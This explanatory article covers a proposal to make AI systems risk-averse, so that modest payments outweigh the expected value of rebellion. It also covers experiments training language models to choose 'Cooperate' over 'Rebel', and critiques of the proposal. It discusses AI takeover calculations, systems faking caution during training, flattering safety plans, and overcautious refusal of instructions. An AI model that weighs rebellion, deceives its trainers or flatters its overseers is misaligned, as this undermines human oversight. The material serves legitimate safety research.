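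Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because an agent with this function makes the same choice about a gamble however rich it is. Adding c dollars to every outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same number, e^(−αc), so the agent ranks its options as before. With α = 0.01, it prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, whether it starts with nothing or with a million dollars. An agent whose utility was the square root of its wealth would also take the $40 if it started with nothing, but it would take the gamble if it started with $10,000.

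In the main example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving the system unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, people promise to pay it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their word. The options are worth:

Rebel: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Cooperate: 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

Cooperating is worth more when e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln(51), or $393.18. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. More generally, if p is the probability of payment and q is the probability that a rebellion would succeed, the offer must be more than (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

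| Chance that people pay | Offer needed to match a 50% chance of unlimited wealth |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No offer is enough |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 90% | $81 |

If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 now is worth as much to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying far more, partly in case developers misjudge how cautious the system is and partly because the system might be owed a fair wage.

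A wide range of values for α would work. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the system would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000 but would still cooperate for about $3.9 million. But α = 0.1 would be too high, because the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of getting $394 honestly.

### Why not use a risk function?

A CARA agent is cautious because of how it values money, whereas an agent with a convex risk function is cautious because of how it weights probabilities. In an appendix, Thornley and MacAskill explain why they prefer CARA to rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's.

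One reason is that CARA limits how much any prize can be worth to the system. Suppose instead that the system has the risk function r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. It gives a 50% chance of success a weight of 0.25 and a 51% chance of payment a weight of 0.2601, so people would have to offer it 96% of whatever it could seize. A system can have both a risk function and a bounded utility function, but the bound would then be mainly responsible for keeping the required payment small.

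The other reasons count more directly against risk functions. A CARA agent's choices are unaffected by independent risks it already carries, so a trainer can check whether it chose correctly without knowing what else it owns or expects to earn. The racetrack gambler loses most of her caution about a small bet once she counts the other risks in her life. A trainer who wanted to reward her kind of caution would need to know about all those risks.

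CARA also satisfies Independence and the other standard axioms, which protects it from the usual money pumps, and a CARA agent stays just as cautious when a bet is repeated. Take Samuelson's bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. With α = 0.01, a CARA agent values one such bet at −$35.54 and a hundred of them at exactly a hundred times that, whereas the bettor with r(p) = p² accepts a long enough series. A CARA system that thinks of its choices as one long series therefore will not start accepting such bets, and many copies of it would not agree to take them together.

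The drawback of this stability is that it means refusing the hundred bets, which win $5,000 on average and lose money less than once in 2,000 tries. A person who refused them would seem foolish. Thornley and MacAskill grant that CARA preferences look unwise, but recommend them because a reflective system would find no inconsistency in them that might lead it to change them.

### What this means for ties

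A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it loses nothing by tossing a coin between options it ranks equally. With α = 0.01, it values a 50% chance of $100 at $37.99, and it values a coin flip between that gamble and a certain $37.99 at the same amount. An agent with r(p) = p² that values every dollar equally ranks the same gamble equally with a certain $25, but it values a coin flip between the two at only $18.75.

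An AI system can rank two actions equally even when one of them is dangerous for everyone else. If people offered exactly the amount that made cooperation and rebellion equally attractive, the system could decide by tossing a coin, and there would be a one-in-four chance of a successful rebellion. One more dollar would break the tie, but people are unlikely to know the exact amount that produces it, which is another reason to pay well above the minimum.

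Other ways of making AI systems cautious do give them a reason to avoid coin flips. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that reduced rare but harmful answers by training a model to improve its average reward in the worst cases. This average, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk, is a special case of Buchak's formula with a convex risk function. If we average over the worst half of cases, the racetrack bets f and g tie at 2, but a coin flip between them is worth only 1.75.

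### From small gambles to enormous ones

The simplest way to instil CARA is to train a model on questions about hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest using real ones. A trainer might offer the system a choice between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing, and reward whichever choice has the higher expected utility under the target utility function. The system could then spend its winnings on anything not dangerous. With α = 0.01, the right choice is the gamble, because a CARA agent values it as much as a certain payment of about $4.88.

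Their most ambitious method pays the system during ordinary training. Suppose the system's score on each task runs from 0 to 1, and the trainer pays it −100 × ln(1 − 0.9 × score) dollars. It gets about $60 for a score of 0.5 and $230 for a perfect score. With α = 0.01, its utility from the payment is 0.9 times its score, so whatever raises its expected score also raises its expected utility. The trainer does not need to know what probability the system assigns to each result.

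This method can't train an attitude to risk on tasks that can only be passed or failed, because there are just two possible payments and any system would try to get the larger one. For such tasks, Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the system bet on its own success. A more basic weakness is that a high score would not show that a system had learned the intended attitude to money, because a system that ignored its pay and cared only about its score would do equally well.

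Developers cannot safely train a system by giving it real opportunities to take over the world, so whatever method they use, they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to much larger ones. It may not, because very different utility functions can lead to the same choices between small gambles. For example, the square-root agent with no savings also takes $40 over an even chance of $100. But if rebellion offered a 50% chance of anything above $410, the agent would choose it over a 51% chance of $394.

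In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested how far such caution carries over to much larger stakes. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices between a higher chance of a modest amount (labelled "Cooperate") and a lower chance of an astronomically large amount (labelled "Rebel").

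| Training at low stakes | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers | about 70% |
| A method called tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

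The largest prizes were 98 orders of magnitude bigger than those in training, so it is striking that any of the caution carried over. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in Gemma and Llama models. Steering looks like the least dependable method. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reported that it worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

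Still, the best-trained models chose "Rebel" about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues say the models' behaviour is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. A separate reward model did better, scoring cautious reasoning above both neutral and overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. However, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. The test questions were also simplified versions of a rebellion, and none gave the model a real chance to seize anything.

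The caution partly carried over to gambles with other things at stake, such as computing time, lives saved and a user's money. This is encouraging evidence that the models learned something general, but the proposal is for a system to be cautious about its own resources, and a user might want it to take reasonable risks with hers.

### Would the payments work?

Critics' main objection is that the proposal may fail as systems become more capable. A system with $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would risk losing that money by rebelling only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. But a very powerful system might be that confident. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope that people can first pay weaker systems to admit to bad goals and to help make later systems safe.

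One critic suggested in online discussion that reckless systems might be better because they would rebel early, fail, and give the world clear evidence of the danger, whereas cautious ones might wait until they were likely to win. Thornley replied that even a reckless system would rebel only if it saw some real chance of success, and that people can get evidence more safely. For example, they could give a system $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and promise not to punish it for doing something else. A system with bad goals would spend the money on those goals instead. The critic still thought that a failed takeover would convince far more people, but agreed that cautious systems were probably preferable overall.

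Work that people cannot yet judge is harder to buy. If they pay for a safety plan only when they like it, a system has a reason to write one that merely sounds good. Thornley proposes paying the wage whether or not people adopt the plan, provided the system does as asked, and adding a bonus years later if the plan proves good. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, a five-year wait raises the $394 to $633. This arrangement removes the reason to flatter people only if the system expects them to be around later, able to judge its work and willing to pay.

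A company may also need its AI to take business risks. Thornley and MacAskill compare the AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with her own savings but whose bonus encourages her to take risks with the fund's money. The company could set the AI's pay so that its utility, rather than the pay itself, rises in proportion to profits. The AI would then rank business plans by expected profit.

The treatment of losses is a more serious problem. The utility curve flattens for gains but gets steeper as losses grow, so an outcome as bad as losing $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million when α is 0.01. The system would give up a near-certainty of unlimited gains to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome. If it cared about human welfare in this way, it might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that it might even try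 to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. They advise developers not to combine CARA with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

Someone who could threaten the system with a terrible outcome might also be able to control it. Thornley replies that developers can watch the system more closely than an outsider can, so it would have more reason to believe that the developers' rewards and penalties depended on its behaviour. This reply depends on the developers keeping that advantage. A utility function that also levelled off for losses would weaken threats, but it would no longer be CARA, so the system's choices would again depend on its wealth and its other risks.

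A system that already has bad goals might also fake caution during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil caution before a system can do this, and cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. The tests on Qwen did not involve a model that was trying to deceive its trainers, so they cannot resolve this concern.

### Whose attitude to risk?

An AI assistant that invests a user's savings or books her flights takes risks on her behalf. A series of reports on "risk alignment" discusses whether the assistant should adopt her attitude to risk, and compares two models. In the first, the assistant is a proxy that should choose as its user would. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool, and its developer sets, or at least limits, its attitude to risk to get good results.

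The proxy model allows for people's different attitudes to risk, and for the fact that someone may feel wronged if an assistant gambles with her money, even when the gamble pays off. But a proxy for a reckless user would be reckless too, and other people might bear the losses. The developer may be liable for those losses, and owes a duty of care to the public as well as to the user. A reasonable compromise would be to let the user choose the assistant's attitude to risk within limits that are narrower where other people could be hurt.

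A proxy also has to learn its user's attitude to risk. According to the reports, what people actually do is better evidence than what they say they would do in a hypothetical case, and their general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. The finding about lotteries is awkward for developers, because RLHF relies on comparing pairs of options. It is consistent with experiments in which many people answered differently when they saw the same two lotteries again. The reports suggest that sorting users into a few broad classes may work better than trying to learn each person's attitude exactly.

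*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes a technique that might suit such classes. The technique trains one model whose caution the operator can adjust at the time of use, instead of a separate model for each level of caution.

However, a broad class such as "cautious" would not tell an assistant how to break its user's ties. If she is cautious because she has a concave utility function, the assistant can toss a coin between two investments she ranks equally. If she has a convex risk function instead, she may want it to pick one without tossing a coin. The assistant could avoid the problem by always picking the first investment on the list, which leaves neither kind of user worse off, provided that she knows the rule.

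### Risk attitudes that nobody trained

An agent can also act as if it were cautious or reckless even though its designer gave it no attitude to risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that maximise their total expected reward but have to stop if they run out of some resource. In their example, the resource is a user's patience, which rises or falls with each of an assistant's answers. The user ends the conversation if it reaches zero.

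| Answer | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Value in the last round, with 10 units of patience left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

When plenty of patience is left, the assistant gives the moderate answer. When only 10 units are left in the last round, it can lose at most 10, so it treats −20 and −100 as equally bad and gives the very detailed answer. The user would be better off with the moderate answer, because they may suffer the full harm of a terrible one.

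When many rounds remain, the same shortage of patience makes the assistant cautious. With 200 rounds left, a 5% risk of ending the conversation lowers expected future reward by about 70 points. Asking harmless questions until the user has enough patience to tolerate a bad answer lowers it by only about 60. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the assistant starts avoiding the risky action when the number of rounds left is above a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200.

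Increasing the penalty for a terrible answer does not help in the last round, because at most the first 10 points of it affect the assistant. Instead, the designer would have to raise the reward for asking a question above 9. This works only because asking a question can never lead to the terrible result. If every action carried some risk of that result, no change to the rewards could rule it out.

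These results assume one resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly, so real systems may not fit them as closely. The results still complicate any test of a trained attitude to risk, because an agent may avoid gambles to protect its future rewards or take them because it has little left to lose. A tester could distinguish these reasons from a trained attitude by changing the agent's resources and the number of rounds it expects.

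A limit on losses can also make two answers tie for the assistant but not for the user. In the last round with exactly 50 units of patience left, the moderate and very detailed answers are both worth 7 to the assistant, but they are worth 7 and 4.5 to a user who bears the full loss. If the assistant chose between them by tossing a coin, it would lose nothing, while the user would lose 1.25 points on average.
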